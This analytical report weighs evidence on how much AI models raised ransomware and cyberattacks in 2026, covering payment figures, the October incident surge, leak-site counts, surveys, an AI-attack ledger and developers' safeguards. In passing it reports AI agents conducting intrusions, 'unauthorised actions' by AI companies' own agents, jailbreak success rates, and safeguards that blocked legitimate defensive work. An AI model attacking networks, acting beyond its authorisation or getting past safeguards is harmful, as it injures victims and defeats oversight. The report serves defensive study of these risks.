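The figure in Sophos' *State of Ransomware 2026* is so much higher partly because it leaves out victims who lost only data and those who stopped the attack before encryption. It has stayed near 50% for four years, which is further evidence that refusals to pay are a bigger problem for data thieves than for gangs that encrypt.

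Hinton (2026) reports GuidePoint's figures in *Fewer Ransomware Victims Pay. Those Who Do Pay More, GuidePoint Finds*. In 2025, half of GuidePoint's 18 negotiating clients paid an average of $240,000, for a total of about $2.2 million. In 2026, about six of 29 paid, for a total of about $1.9 million. GuidePoint had 61% more cases, but the criminals collected slightly less from them. With so few payments, the total would have risen instead if a couple of clients had decided differently.

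Chainalysis, which has the best estimate of total ransom revenue, put it at $820 million in 2025, down from $892 million in 2024, according to Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low*. The number of reported victims rose 50% that year, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Payments Decline 8% as Attacks Surge 50%*, so revenue per reported victim fell by almost 40%. According to Lyne and MacColl, criminals would adopt AI faster if their profits fell.

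Later revisions may erase the 8% fall in revenue, because Chainalysis usually finds more payments after its first estimate. It first put the 2024 total at $813 million and later raised it, and ASIS International's *Global Ransomware Payments Reached $1.1B in 2023* reports that Chainalysis once raised its 2022 total by 24%. Even if the 2025 figure rises as much as the 2024 figure did, revenue would be roughly flat while the number of victims rose by half.

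### What payments reveal about uplift

A ransom payment is good evidence that an attack worked from the criminal's point of view, because it means the attacker got in, did enough damage or stole valuable enough data, and made a believable threat. Counting break-ins would make all 14 companies the Ethiopian hacker broke into successes, whether or not they paid. Regular ransom payments to new groups would be better evidence that AI had turned ordinary people into successful extortionists, although investigators would still have to show that AI made the difference.

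Payment rates also help correct the counts of victims listed on leak sites. Gangs usually don't list victims who have paid, so the lists grow when more victims refuse, even if the number of attacks stays the same. GuidePoint Security counted 1,591 listed victims in the second quarter of 2025 and 2,279 a year later, a 43% rise. Over that year, Coveware's payment rate fell from 26% to 19%. If those rates applied to all victims, and gangs listed everyone who refused and nobody who paid, then attacks rose by 31%, from about 2,150 (1,591 ÷ 0.74) to about 2,814 (2,279 ÷ 0.81). The number of victims who paid fell slightly, from about 559 to 535. These assumptions are crude, but the calculation shows how the number of listed victims can rise sharply without more victims paying.

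Payment data could also help show which attackers gain from AI. If AI mostly brings in beginners, the number of victims should rise while the share who pay falls. If AI mostly helps established gangs negotiate, the share who pay and the size of payments should both rise. The low payment rates of 2026 fit the first pattern, but better backups and better legal advice would explain them just as well.

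Coveware's count of "lone wolves", meaning individuals and very small groups, doesn't settle whether more break-ins lead to more paid ransoms. Their share of cases rose from 13% to 17% in the second quarter of 2026, then fell to 6% in the third. Victims of clumsy beginners may also never hire a negotiator, and Coveware wouldn't see those cases.

The Chainalysis total shows that AI hadn't caused a boom in ransom income by the end of 2025. Coveware's and GuidePoint's latest figures stop at the end of September 2026, so they can't show whether the jump in break-ins that security firms reported in October has made criminals richer. Fourth-quarter data will give only a first indication, because payments can come months after a break-in.

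### Harm without a ransom

Criminals' income is a poor measure of what their attacks cost. The ransomware attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover in 2025 did more than $2.5 billion in economic damage, according to The Record, about three times what Chainalysis traced in ransom payments worldwide that year. The casino company MGM refused to pay in 2023 and put its losses at over $100 million. In the Sophos survey, the average cost of recovery rose 11% to $1.7 million.

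Refusing to pay makes future attacks less rewarding for criminals, but it doesn't undo the current one. If AI doubled the number of break-ins and the share of victims who paid fell by half, criminals would collect as many ransoms as before, but twice as many organisations would need to recover.

Data theft also harms people who have no say in whether anyone pays. The 195 million records from the Mexican agencies could expose people to fraud even if the thief never makes money from them. A beginner who publishes files too early can also do lasting damage without earning anything.

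Low payments may make attacks more destructive. In February and October 2026, Coveware predicted that some groups would return to encrypting data, because victims pay more reliably when they can't work. In the Sophos survey, attackers encrypted data in 56% of attacks, up from 50% a year earlier. But Palo Alto Networks saw encryption become less common in its 2025 cases, so a return to encryption isn't well established. If it happens, agents that can find and destroy backups would raise criminals' income and the cost to victims.

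## Whether attack counts show the effect of AI

In late October 2026, some security companies got so many calls for help that they turned victims away. The industry calls the month "Black October" and mostly blames AI. A jump in attacks is roughly what you'd expect if agents help ordinary attackers a lot, but attack counts also rise for other reasons, several of which coincided that month.

### What the firms reported

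Reuters surveyed 16 incident response, technology and insurance firms, and most reported a dramatic rise in breaches. Many put it at 30% to 100%. Claims Journal, which carried the story, gives these figures:

| Firm | Change reported | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Sygnia | Attacks tripled | A year earlier |
| Kroll | Incidents up 72% | A year earlier |
| LevelBlue | Incidents up 60% | A year earlier |
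| Rapid7 | Incidents up 41%, severe ones level | A year earlier |
| Booz Allen Hamilton | Incidents up 27% | A year earlier |
| Sophos | Incidents flat, billable hours up 23% | A year earlier |
| Huntress | Incidents flat | A year earlier |
| Arctic Wolf, eSentire and Veeam | Incidents or critical cases up about two-thirds | A year earlier or another comparable period |
| Cisco | Incidents more than doubled | Its 2026 average |
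| GuidePoint Security | Calls from regular customers up fivefold | Not stated |
| Wiz | Requests to investigate suspected breaches up threefold | Not stated |

Seven firms compared their incidents or attacks with a year earlier, and the median was Rapid7's 41% increase. That is a large rise, but much smaller than the rise reported in headlines. Kobie (2026) opens *Security companies are turning away would-be clients* by saying that breaches have doubled since last year, the top of the range that Reuters gave. With so few firms, whose clients differ in size, country and industry, the median could easily have been 20% or 70%.

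A year-on-year rise is also weak evidence of a jump in October. Christiaan Beek of Rapid7 described "a year-long climb in volume", and a steady rise of 2.9% a month would leave incidents 41% higher after a year without any jump in October. Cisco's figure is better evidence of a sudden rise. Its October volume was more than double the average for the year so far, whereas steady growth of 2.9% a month would put October only about 13% above that average.

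Rapid7's flat count of severe incidents matters because getting into a company was never the main obstacle to an attack. If agents were helping beginners complete attacks, severe incidents should have risen too. Perhaps many of the extra intruders got in and didn't know what to do next, or defenders caught them early. Better alarms could also have revealed minor intrusions that Rapid7 would previously have missed. But some of the two-thirds rise at Arctic Wolf, eSentire and Veeam seems to have been in critical cases, unlike the rise at Rapid7.

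The survey covers break-ins of all kinds, not just extortion. On 29 October, the day Sygnia rejected as many victims as it had between January and June, hackers stole $6 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, which was theft rather than extortion. The best sign of a surge in extortion is that a ransomware gang told a victim who was ready to pay that it was too busy and would return "when we have capacity". This doesn't show that the gang used AI to break in, and it's slight evidence that the gang hadn't automated its negotiations, since an agent could have collected the payment.

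### Calls, cases and the PHP flaws

GuidePoint and Wiz reported the largest rises apart from Sygnia's, and both counted requests for help, which can grow much faster than break-ins. When firms are full, a victim has to call several of them. Suppose one firm in ten is normally too busy to take a new case, so that a victim makes 1.1 calls on average before finding help. If half the firms are too busy, the average is two calls. Total calls would then rise 1.8 times with no extra victims, and 2.5 times if the number of victims rose by 40%. (This explains less of GuidePoint's increase, because its callers were regular customers, who presumably try GuidePoint first.)

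Firms can also run out of staff because each case takes more work. Troy Bettencourt, who leads incident response at Palo Alto Networks, said in Sabin (2026), *The humans burning out on AI's cyber frontlines*, that investigations one consultant could once handle now need five to 20 people. Sophos billed 23% more hours for the same number of incidents. A shortage of investigators therefore doesn't by itself show that more companies were hacked, though harder cases might be a sign of more capable attackers.

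Many of the callers in late October were worried about PHP, the programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites. Researchers using AI models had found two decade-old flaws in it, and the news broke around 21 October. Samantha Lewis, who heads threat intelligence at the security company Armadin, told Axios that customers flooded her team with requests to find out whether they were exposed. Her team spent days sorting through hundreds of supposed exploits, many of which didn't work. Such requests create work for a security firm even if no criminal has attacked its customers.

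Attackers used the flaws. Lake reports that CISA added them to its catalogue of actively exploited flaws on 26 October, five days after saying it had seen no exploitation. The listing doesn't show how many organisations were hit.

The PHP flaws are another possible explanation for the surge, but they don't rule out a role for AI, because AI helped find them. In a loose sense, any break-in through PHP that month was a consequence of AI. Once the flaws were public, however, criminals without AI could also wait for someone else's exploit code and use it, so many of the attackers may have gained little from having AI themselves.

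The PHP flaws can't explain the whole month either. Only 11 days of October remained when they were disclosed, and Bettencourt said on 30 October that demand for his team had been rising for six weeks. Justin Timothy of GuidePoint was also swamped before the disclosure, because ransomware gangs were returning from a summer lull.

Lake's account of "Black October" includes human error and unauthorised actions by AI companies' own agents. Grouping these with criminal attacks under one name probably leads people to overestimate how many criminals were attacking with AI.

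### What the leak sites show

Researchers can use gangs' leak sites to count extortion victims without relying on security firms' caseloads. Data Breaches Digest's *Data-Leaking Ransomware Report* (2026) records 1,085 victims for October 2026, claimed by 65 groups, ten of which were new.

October's count is high but not far above the summer's. Check Point Research counted 964 victims in July, 1,042 in August and 824 in September, according to Pogorelec. *Ransomware Attacks Reach Record High for 2026* (Palmer, 2026) reports that NCC Group, a British security consultancy, counted 1,073 in August. If these trackers count in roughly the same way, October was about a third above September and barely above August.

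Ransomware attacks usually rise in October. In 2025, they rose 41%, from 421 in September to 594 in October, according to NCC Group's *Monthly Threat Pulse* (2025). Matt Hull, the company's head of threat intelligence, told SecurityBrief UK that October "marks a seasonal shift" into one of criminals' busier periods. The technology research site Comparitech also describes a significant increase that month in its *Ransomware roundup* (2025). So the autumn rise on the leak sites was, if anything, slightly smaller in 2026 than in 2025, when no public model could yet take over AISI's weakly defended practice network.

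Leak sites may lag behind attacks, since attackers usually negotiate before listing a victim. Some companies hacked in late October would appear only in November or December, so the October total can't rule out the surge that security firms reported. But it suggests that much of any surge either hadn't reached the leak sites yet or wasn't extortion.

Comparing one tracker's count with another's can be misleading, because their counts can differ widely. For the third quarter of 2025, NCC Group counted 1,125 attacks, while growth figures from Comparitech imply about 1,630 and those from the software company Nord Security imply about 1,930. Comparing NCC's count with Check Point's 2,830 for the third quarter of 2026 would suggest a rise of about 150%. Trackers that used their own counts for both quarters reported rises of 50% and 61%.

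The counts also differ over shorter periods. Nord Security counted 8.6% more attacks in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, and Comparitech counted 27% more. Comparitech's US count rose 34% over the same period, while Cohesity, a data protection company, saw US attacks decline, according to *The biggest change in ransomware* (Woollacott, 2026). The two US figures may not cover the same months. Industrial ransomware rose 11% in the third quarter, according to *Industrial Ransomware Analysis for Q3 2026* (Mooney, 2026), from the security company Dragos. With differences this large, it would be hard to tell whether AI had raised attacks by 10% or 20% in a quarter.

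All these trackers rely on criminals' own claims. Victims had confirmed only 247 (about 9%) of the 2,627 attacks that Comparitech counted in the third quarter, according to *Q3 2026 Sets New Record for Ransomware Attacks* (Coker, 2026). The other 91% aren't necessarily false, because most victims have good reasons to keep quiet. But only 33 of the 173 new claims in the week to 9 September came with signs of leaked data, according to *Weekly Ransomware & Data Leak Intelligence* (eCrime.ch, 2026).

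A new listing also doesn't always mean a new break-in. A group called DeadLock posted most of its victims in one batch in July, apparently from older attacks. The Gentlemen, one of the two largest gangs, hacked a South African technology company, collected a ransom from it, and then began listing the company's clients as separate victims. A gang can add several entries from one break-in this way without any help from AI.

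Governments have so far mostly commented on particular attacks. Kobie reports that Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, said a November attack on the Department for Work and Pensions used AI, and that Canada's government said AI attacks had hit its digital infrastructure. These statements are stronger evidence than a vendor's guess if intelligence agencies back them, but two governments' accounts of attacks on themselves don't show how often attacks use AI.

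### Other reasons for a record year

Nord Security's researchers explain the 50% annual rise without AI in Palmer (2026), *Ransomware Attacks Rise as Rival Gangs Vie For Market Supremacy*. They argue that police action against LockBit, BlackCat and RansomHub held down attacks in 2025, so 2026 looks worse by comparison. They also point to competition between Qilin and The Gentlemen. The founder of The Gentlemen apparently used to run one of Qilin's best affiliate crews, fell out with Qilin over an unpaid share, and lured his former colleagues away by offering 90% of each ransom instead of the usual 70% to 80%. Both gangs have also taken to stealing data without encrypting it, which is quicker and lets one group hit many victims at once.

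NCC Group's figures fit the idea that growth comes in bursts. Its *Monthly Threat Pulse* (2026) shows the monthly count of attacks rising from 421 in September 2025 to 783 in December. NCC Group later reported a count of 749 for May 2026, which then rose to 1,073 by August. AI agents improved a great deal between December and May, but the count barely changed. If agents were the main cause of growth, either criminals took months to adopt them, which is possible, or something else was holding attacks back.

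Reported victims had already risen 50% in 2025, when Rafe Pilling of Sophos was still describing AI use as the exception among ransomware gangs. If the causes of that growth continued, they would explain a rise of about 50% in 2026 without any contribution from AI. But the growth might not have continued without AI, since fewer victims pay now and some gangs might have given up. In that case, AI could be responsible for much of the growth in 2026 even though the growth rate hardly changed.

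The best evidence of an AI effect in the leak-site data is the number of new ransomware brands. If AI lets more people take up extortion, you'd expect many small new brands to appear. Check Point Research saw 117 brands claim victims in the third quarter of 2026, up from 91 in the second, and 42 of the 117 had never claimed any before. The ten biggest groups' share of victims fell from 71% in the first quarter to 49% in the third.

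But experienced criminals can be behind a new name. The Gentlemen began as a brand for people already in the business, and affiliates who left LockBit after the police disrupted it seem to have joined rival groups. In one week, eCrime.ch found six names with no activity in the previous 30 days, and suggests that they could be new campaigns, rebrands or old infrastructure coming back. The number of brands would be much better evidence of AI's effect if researchers could show that the people behind the new ones had not carried out such attacks before.

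Nord Security found that gangs still get in through stolen passwords, accounts without a second login step, and unpatched software. An AI agent can try stolen passwords too, so these entry methods don't show whether an attacker used an agent.

### How would a victim know?

Some survey publishers claim to measure AI's role directly by asking victims. In October 2026, CBS News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds* reported that 84% of surveyed victims said criminals had used AI in the attacks on them. The figure comes from the *2026 Ransomware Risk Report*, which appears to belong to an annual series by Semperis, an identity security company. Semperis' *Ransomware Risk Report* describes the series as a study of IT and security professionals, and Semperis (2025) reports that the 2025 edition covered nearly 1,500 organisations.

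*Two-Thirds of Ransomware Victims Say AI Boosted Attack Effectiveness* (Palmer, 2026) reports a similar result from a July survey by Proofpoint, which sells email security. Of the organisations that had suffered a ransomware attack, 65% said AI made the attack more effective. Proofpoint concluded that evidence of AI involvement was "the norm, not the exception", almost the opposite of what Pilling had said nine months earlier. AI use did spread in that time, but Proofpoint was describing what victims believed, while Pilling was describing what his company's researchers saw of the gangs.

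A victim sees an email, a login, some commands and a ransom note, but usually can't see whether the attacker used AI. Occasionally there is direct evidence, such as malware that contacts a language model or agent logs that the attacker left behind. Otherwise the victim has to guess from the quality of the messages and commands. In Proofpoint's survey, 40% of respondents said the attack succeeded because the first message looked legitimate.

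A convincing email is weak evidence that the attacker used AI. Suppose attackers use AI to write half of their emails, and that 90% of the AI-written emails look flawless, as do 60% of the others, because competent criminals could always copy a real invoice. Of every 100 emails, 75 would look flawless, and 45 of those would be written with AI. Receiving a flawless email should therefore raise a victim's estimate of the chance that AI was used only from 50% to 60%. If the victim then ticks a box marked "AI was involved", the survey records weak evidence as fact. Proofpoint's *2026 AI-Era Ransomware Report* (2026) goes further, saying that victims "confirmed" that AI use made the attack more effective.

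Survey respondents may also overstate the role of AI, because they are often the people whose defences failed, and blaming an attacker with advanced AI is more comfortable than blaming a missing patch. Still, a quarter of Proofpoint's respondents blamed misconfigured or missing controls. Both companies also sell products against the threat they are measuring.

Professional investigators have a similar problem, though they handle it better. ReliaQuest, a security firm, is appropriately cautious in writing that "clues pointed to" attackers using AI for phishing pages and malicious code in the incidents it reviewed. Victims can report much more reliably on things they witnessed. For its 2026 survey, Sophos asked 2,158 victims questions such as how the attacker got in. Software flaws were no longer the most common way in, after three years at the top. That would be mildly surprising if AI had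 already made flaws much easier to exploit, though the survey covers attacks from before October.

Even if the 84% figure is exactly right, it measures use rather than uplift, and nearly all criminals presumably use search engines too. Proofpoint's question about effectiveness is closer to uplift, but to answer it, victims had to compare the attack they suffered with one that never happened. Ryan Kalember, the company's strategy chief, said that AI "hasn't fundamentally changed ransomware" but had materially improved the attacks that lead to it. His conclusion is more modest than the one a reader would draw from "two-thirds", and it is probably better.

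### The withdrawn 80%

An earlier figure of this kind was publicly discredited. *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, April 2025), a working paper from the MIT Sloan School of Management, put the share of ransomware attacks driven by AI at about 80%. Two of its four authors worked for Safe Security, a security vendor.

In September 2025, *When Ransomware Meets AI* (Sivesind, 2025) reported that a study had examined 2,800 incidents from 2023 and 2024 and that AI had powered 80.83% of them. The figure's precision made it look like a measurement, and the article said the statistic "isn't theoretical".

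Security researcher Kevin Beaumont called the paper "absolutely ridiculous", and fellow researcher Marcus Hutchins mocked its methods, according to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward*. The paper cited CISA advisories as evidence, but none of them mentions AI, as Gooding (2025) points out in *Security Community Slams MIT-linked Report Claiming AI Powers 80% of Ransomware*. Critics also found that the paper included malware that had been inactive for years, and they couldn't tell how it determined that AI was involved in an attack, according to Techzine's *Report on AI-driven ransomware gave misleading picture*. MIT took the paper offline by 31 October 2025 and gave the accompanying blog post a more neutral title.

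The way an attacker got in doesn't show whether a person or an AI agent did it. Beaumont, whom Pixel Envy's *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study* quotes as saying that "Generative AI ransomware is not a thing", was right about the paper, but his own argument doesn't work because it relies on entry methods. He argued that incident responders kept finding the same old ones, mainly stolen passwords and unpatched devices. Agents have since broken in using both.

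A researcher who classifies groups instead of attacks can easily produce a figure like 80% by accident. The ten biggest groups claimed 71% of leak-site victims in the first quarter of 2026. If one member of each had once asked a chatbot to fix a script, and the researcher labelled all of those groups' attacks "AI-driven", AI would appear to drive at least 71% of ransomware. Leaked chats show that members of Black Basta used ChatGPT, but this does not mean that ChatGPT carried out the group's attacks.

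The withdrawal shows only that this paper didn't measure the true share, which could still have been high. The 84% from 2026 doesn't confirm the paper's figure. The paper classified old incidents, while the 2026 figure came from asking victims, and neither method can show which tools the attackers used.

### A ledger of 289 reports

*AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public online ledger, takes a more careful approach. It collects published reports of attacks in which someone has stated or credibly suspected that attackers used AI, and grades the evidence for each. By 17 November 2026 it had 289 entries:

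| Grade | What it takes | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | The AI provider, victim, a government or the main investigator states that attackers used AI, with evidence such as provider records or recovered prompts | 146 |
| Strong | A credible firm or agency infers AI use from traces such as the style of the code | 110 |
| Suspected | AI use is plausible, but the evidence is thin, second-hand or the attacker's own claim | 33 |

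FunkSec's ransomware, for example, is graded "strong" because Check Point Research inferred the AI's role from the code and its comments. Besides extortion, the ledger includes espionage cases and frauds that used cloned voices and faked video calls.

The number of entries rose from 27 in 2024 to 80 in 2025 and 177 in 2026 (up to 17 November). The share in which AI did the attack work itself, either alone or with some human direction, also rose, from none in 2024 to 16% (13 of 80) in 2025 and 45% (79 of 177) in 2026.

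Entries in which AI did attack work therefore rose about sixfold, while entries in which it only assisted a person rose 46%, from 67 to 98. If the only change had been publishers' growing interest in AI, you'd expect both kinds to have grown at a similar rate. The difference is decent evidence that criminals and spies started handing more of the work to agents, and it is consistent with the case reports and test results.

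The ledger is much weaker evidence of how many such attacks there were, because it includes an attack only if someone detects it, recognises the AI, and decides to publish. Suppose agents carried out 1,000 attacks in 2025 and 1.3% of them led to a report, which gives the ledger's 13. The 79 in 2026 could mean that attacks only doubled, to 2,000, while the chance of a report tripled to about 4%, because companies had learned what to look for and attacks by agents were newsworthy. But it could also mean that attacks rose tenfold, to 10,000, while the chance of a report fell to 0.8%, because such attacks had become too familiar to be newsworthy. The ledger itself states that its counts "show what got noticed and written up".

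The ledger also has only one independent publisher for 201 of its 289 entries, often a company describing its own discovery. A "confirmed" grade means that attackers used AI, whether or not they needed it or the attack did much harm. The ledger's 177 entries for most of 2026 are few compared with the 1,085 victims that Data Breaches Digest found on leak sites in October alone, although one entry can cover many victims.

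Figures tend to lose their caveats when they are repeated. OECD's *AI-Driven Cyberattacks Escalate, Lowering Barriers for Hackers* (2026), another machine-written database entry, reported the study of banned accounts by Guru and colleagues as "a surge in AI-assisted cyberattacks" that had disrupted critical infrastructure. A set of banned accounts can't show a surge in attacks because it doesn't include a count of attacks.

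### Data that could separate AI from other causes

The October figures would be far more useful if the same firms reported every month, used the same definition of an incident, and counted each victim once, even if it had called several of them. The firms would also need to record how far each intruder got. If more intruders reach companies' backups as more break in, something is supplying the skill that ordinary attackers lacked. If only the break-ins rise, as in Rapid7's figures, the extra attackers are probably failing to get any further.

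Investigators could then check a random sample of cases for traces of AI, instead of publishing the most striking ones. They would record the same signs in each case, such as the number of seconds between a failed command and a corrected one. They would still miss careful attackers, but at a steadier rate, so a trend would be better evidence that attackers' use of AI had changed. Guru and colleagues have taken a step in this direction by contributing some of their results to Verizon's annual report on data breaches.

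Researchers could estimate what attackers would have done without AI by comparing attacks that agents help with a lot to attacks that they help with little. Suppose break-ins through known software flaws rise from 100 to 180 in a year, while break-ins by criminals who visit offices posing as IT staff rise from 100 to 130. Gang rivalry, weaker policing and falling payment rates should push up both. Dividing 1.8 by 1.3 gives about 1.4, so AI might have raised the first kind by about 40%. This estimate would be too high if criminals gave up office visits because using agents was easier, and too low if AI also helped them prepare for the visits. A newly announced flaw like the one in PHP would also distort the estimate, so researchers would want to exclude attacks that used such flaws.

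The timing of changes in attack counts can also help show AI's effect, but October 2026 is hard to interpret because OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra in September, gangs were returning from the summer, and the PHP flaws appeared before the month ended. A major release in a quiet month would be easier to interpret, as would an outage. If a model that many attackers rely on went down for two days, and attacks with signs of an agent fell during the outage and recovered afterwards, neither the season nor the gangs' rivalry could explain the drop. The drop would still understate how much attackers depend on AI, because some would switch to another model and others would wait.

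## How much safeguards and better defence take back

AI companies try to stop criminals from using their models without also cutting off legitimate users, as an outage does. They refuse some requests, watch for misuse, ban accounts and keep their strongest models for people they have vetted. Defenders also use the same models to find and fix flaws before anyone exploits them.

Most test scores don't account for safeguards or better defence. When GPT-6.2 Astra took over AISI's hardened network, AISI had switched off the model's safeguards and no security team was responding. The result shows what the model can do, but a criminal would gain less from it, because the provider may refuse to help, the victim may have fixed the flaw, and the criminal could have carried out some attacks without it.

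### Where the developers draw the line

OpenAI rates its models' hacking ability under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. It rates a model "High" if the model removes existing bottlenecks to scaling attacks, for example by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets". A model is "Critical" if it can, without human intervention, find unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems and write working exploits for them. A model is also "Critical" if it can devise and carry out new strategies for attacking hardened targets, given only a high-level goal.

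OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol High but not Critical because it found that the model could produce pieces of exploits but couldn't carry out a whole attack on a hardened target by itself. GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026, was the first model rated Critical, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, rates both GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol Critical, as quoted in Mowshowitz's AI newsletter *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). The previous Sol, a lower-cost alternative to Astra, had been rated only High, so the top rating reached OpenAI's cheaper line about eleven weeks after its flagship.

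For ransomware, OpenAI's High threshold matters more than its Critical threshold, because ordinary extortionists seldom need to attack hardened targets. OpenAI first treated a model as High in February 2026 (*Path to Astra*, 2026). By OpenAI's standard, AI may have been able to help criminals scale up attacks on ordinary companies about seven months before the first Critical rating drew attention.

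OpenAI's worst-case misuse scenarios are also far from ordinary extortion. They are a self-spreading exploit for widely used software, disruption of critical infrastructure, and an intrusion into international finance that costs billions. OpenAI's rules also forbid stealing a small firm's data, but safeguards good enough to prevent a catastrophe may not prevent such a theft. Much of an extortionist's work inside a network looks like system administration, which makes requests for help with it harder to refuse.

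OpenAI's published evidence for the Critical rating comes from tests of the model, not from comparisons of people with and without it. In the most demanding tests, specialists gave Astra a goal, source code and standard research tools, and let it run up to 64 helper agents. The specialists could supervise but not contribute ideas. Astra had a working attack on a hardened browser after 29 hours. The test version of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public release, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack. In under 12 hours, it also found a way to take full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account.

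These tests come closer to measuring uplift than they may seem to. The specialists contributed no expertise, so a novice with the same setup and no safeguards might have got the same result if they knew what to ask for.

Anthropic doesn't seem to have an equivalent cyber threshold. Its latest decisions under the Responsible Scaling Policy, which it uses to judge dangerous abilities, concern biology, autonomy and misalignment (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*). The system card covers cyber in a separate chapter. In September's card for the 5.1 versions, Anthropic called their cyber abilities the strongest overall of any model it had released, and named four sets of tests on which Mythos 5.1 substantially outperformed Claude Opus 5.

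Anthropic's judgment of the risk is easier to see in how it releases the models. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes one underlying model in two forms. Fable has strong cyber and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while Mythos is for organisations that apply through a verification programme.

For biology, Anthropic has at least asked people about uplift. In one exercise that Mowshowitz quotes, 13 of 16 participants said they couldn't have finished the task within 16 hours without Mythos 5.2. These guesses are much weaker evidence than a comparison with a control group, but they are about how much the model helped.

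The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines its cyber threshold by uplift. A model reaches the threshold when it helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale. This definition is better for this purpose than a list of tasks a model can do, but it is harder to apply, because a benchmark can't measure how much harm attackers would have done without the model.

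*Gemini 4 Argon* (Google, 2026), a safety report from October, assesses misuse for cyberattacks and describes a trusted-access scheme called the Fairwind Program. Later that month, *Gemini 4 Carbon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) introduced a stronger model in the same family, with what Google calls state-of-the-art cybersecurity ability. Google gave it to cyber defenders first, according to *Gemini 4 Carbon tops AI rankings, and cyber defenders get it first* (Constantin, 2026). Google may have done this because it thought the model could help attackers a lot, but a restricted launch is also good publicity for a security product.

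### What the safeguards block

OpenAI uses several layers of safeguards. It trains the model to refuse harmful requests and applies a stricter standard to accounts it considers high-risk. While the model is answering, a fast classifier picks out conversations about hacking, and a slower reasoning model decides whether to block the response. OpenAI may restrict or ban accounts that keep causing concern. Vetted security workers can apply for fewer refusals through the Daybreak Blue programme.

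This arrangement allows a useful comparison, because OpenAI tested the same models on the same kinds of defensive work with ordinary access and with Daybreak Blue:

| Share of tasks completed | GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | GPT-5.6 Sol, vetted access | GPT-6 Astra, ordinary access | GPT-6 Astra, vetted access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a test exploit to confirm a flaw | 5% | 90% | 2.4% | 92% |
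| Simulated attacks to test defences | 8% | 66% | 7.4% | 76.9% |

The restrictions on ordinary access therefore cut Astra's success by about 97% at writing exploits and 90% at simulated attacks. These are the closest published figures to a measure of what safeguards take back. But the requests were for help with defence, and a criminal may try harder to get an answer. The tasks are also closer to a security researcher's work than to an extortionist's.

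OpenAI separately tested how well its models resist deliberate attempts to get round the safeguards. Astra refused 91.5% of those requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the share that got through fell from 41% to 8.5%. The effect on a whole attack could be larger. If an attacker needed three pieces of forbidden help and asked once for each, the chance of getting all three would fall from 6.9% (0.41³) to 0.06% (0.085³). Real attackers can try again, and their successes aren't independent, so the true improvement is probably much smaller. Monitoring and bans matter because they limit how long someone can keep trying.

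In further tests, OpenAI's staff found new weaknesses, which the company says it then addressed. Four outside firms found no weaknesses that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one.

Safeguards don't improve with every release. OpenAI saw resistance fall in GPT-6.2 and changed what both models would refuse. Anthropic had a more public failure in June 2026, when the US government imposed export controls because of a way round Fable 5's safeguards. Fable 5 returned with a classifier that blocks that technique in over 99% of cases, according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026). That result is encouraging, but it is little guide to how well the safeguards would block a new technique.

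Anthropic also sends some risky requests to a weaker model instead of refusing them. After Fable 5's return, users complained that it had become less intelligent. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), a post on a software blog, explains that the model was unchanged but a classifier was passing the hardest tasks to Claude Opus 4.8. Legitimate users still get an answer this way, but criminals still get whatever uplift the weaker model provides. That could be a lot for a novice if the weaker model's own safeguards don't stop them, since even the older Opus 4.6 solved every challenge in RAND's re-test.

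In summer 2026, Aaron Walton of Expel told Axios that hackers were still more likely to use Claude and ChatGPT than open-weight models. Safeguards evidently hadn't driven them away, though refusals did slow people down in RAND's trial. Criminals who stay on a monitored service can still lose their accounts, and their requests help the provider recognise other criminals.

### What they cost everyone else

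A defender without vetted access faces the same restrictions as a criminal. Someone who asks Astra for a test exploit to check whether a flaw in their company's software is exploitable would get one about one time in 40. This is a substantial drawback, because security teams with more flaws than they can fix need to know which to fix first.

Both organisations and individuals can apply for Daybreak access, but a small firm with one overworked IT person is less likely to apply than a bank with a security department. Even for vetted users, Astra with Daybreak Blue fully completed only 3.5% of a separate set of advanced and more open-ended hacking requests.

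The safeguards also hinder people whose work has nothing to do with security. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model, so any difference between their scores comes from the safeguards. On Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work, Fable scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos, a gap that paddo attributes to cyber safeguards interfering with tasks that involved no hacking.

OpenAI warned before Astra's launch that the model's checks would cause more friction than it ultimately wanted and might pause or stop legitimate work, including long tasks with no obvious connection to security. It plans to loosen the checks, so some of the protection measured in September may be temporary unless OpenAI gets better at distinguishing criminals from legitimate users.

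### Why open-weight models set a limit

A provider can't monitor or ban someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer. If criminals are willing to switch to open-weight models, safeguards on the best closed models can therefore remove at most the extra help those models give attackers over the best open-weight one.

Suppose an unrestricted closed model would raise a novice's chance of completing an attack by 30 percentage points, and an open-weight model would raise it by 18. Suppose also that safeguards keep 90% of novices from using the closed model. If those novices give up, the average uplift falls from 30 points to 3. If they all switch to the open-weight model, it falls only to 19.2 points (0.9 × 18 + 0.1 × 30), so the safeguards take back just over a third of the uplift. If every blocked novice switches, even perfect safeguards would take back only 12 of the 30 points.

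The size of that difference depends on how far open-weight models trail closed ones. AISI most recently estimated that GLM-5.2 trailed by four months on shorter hacking tasks and almost seven months on its simulated company. If the length of task that leading models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, closed models can handle tasks about 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as open-weight models can, or even longer now that the best closed models have beaten that trend.

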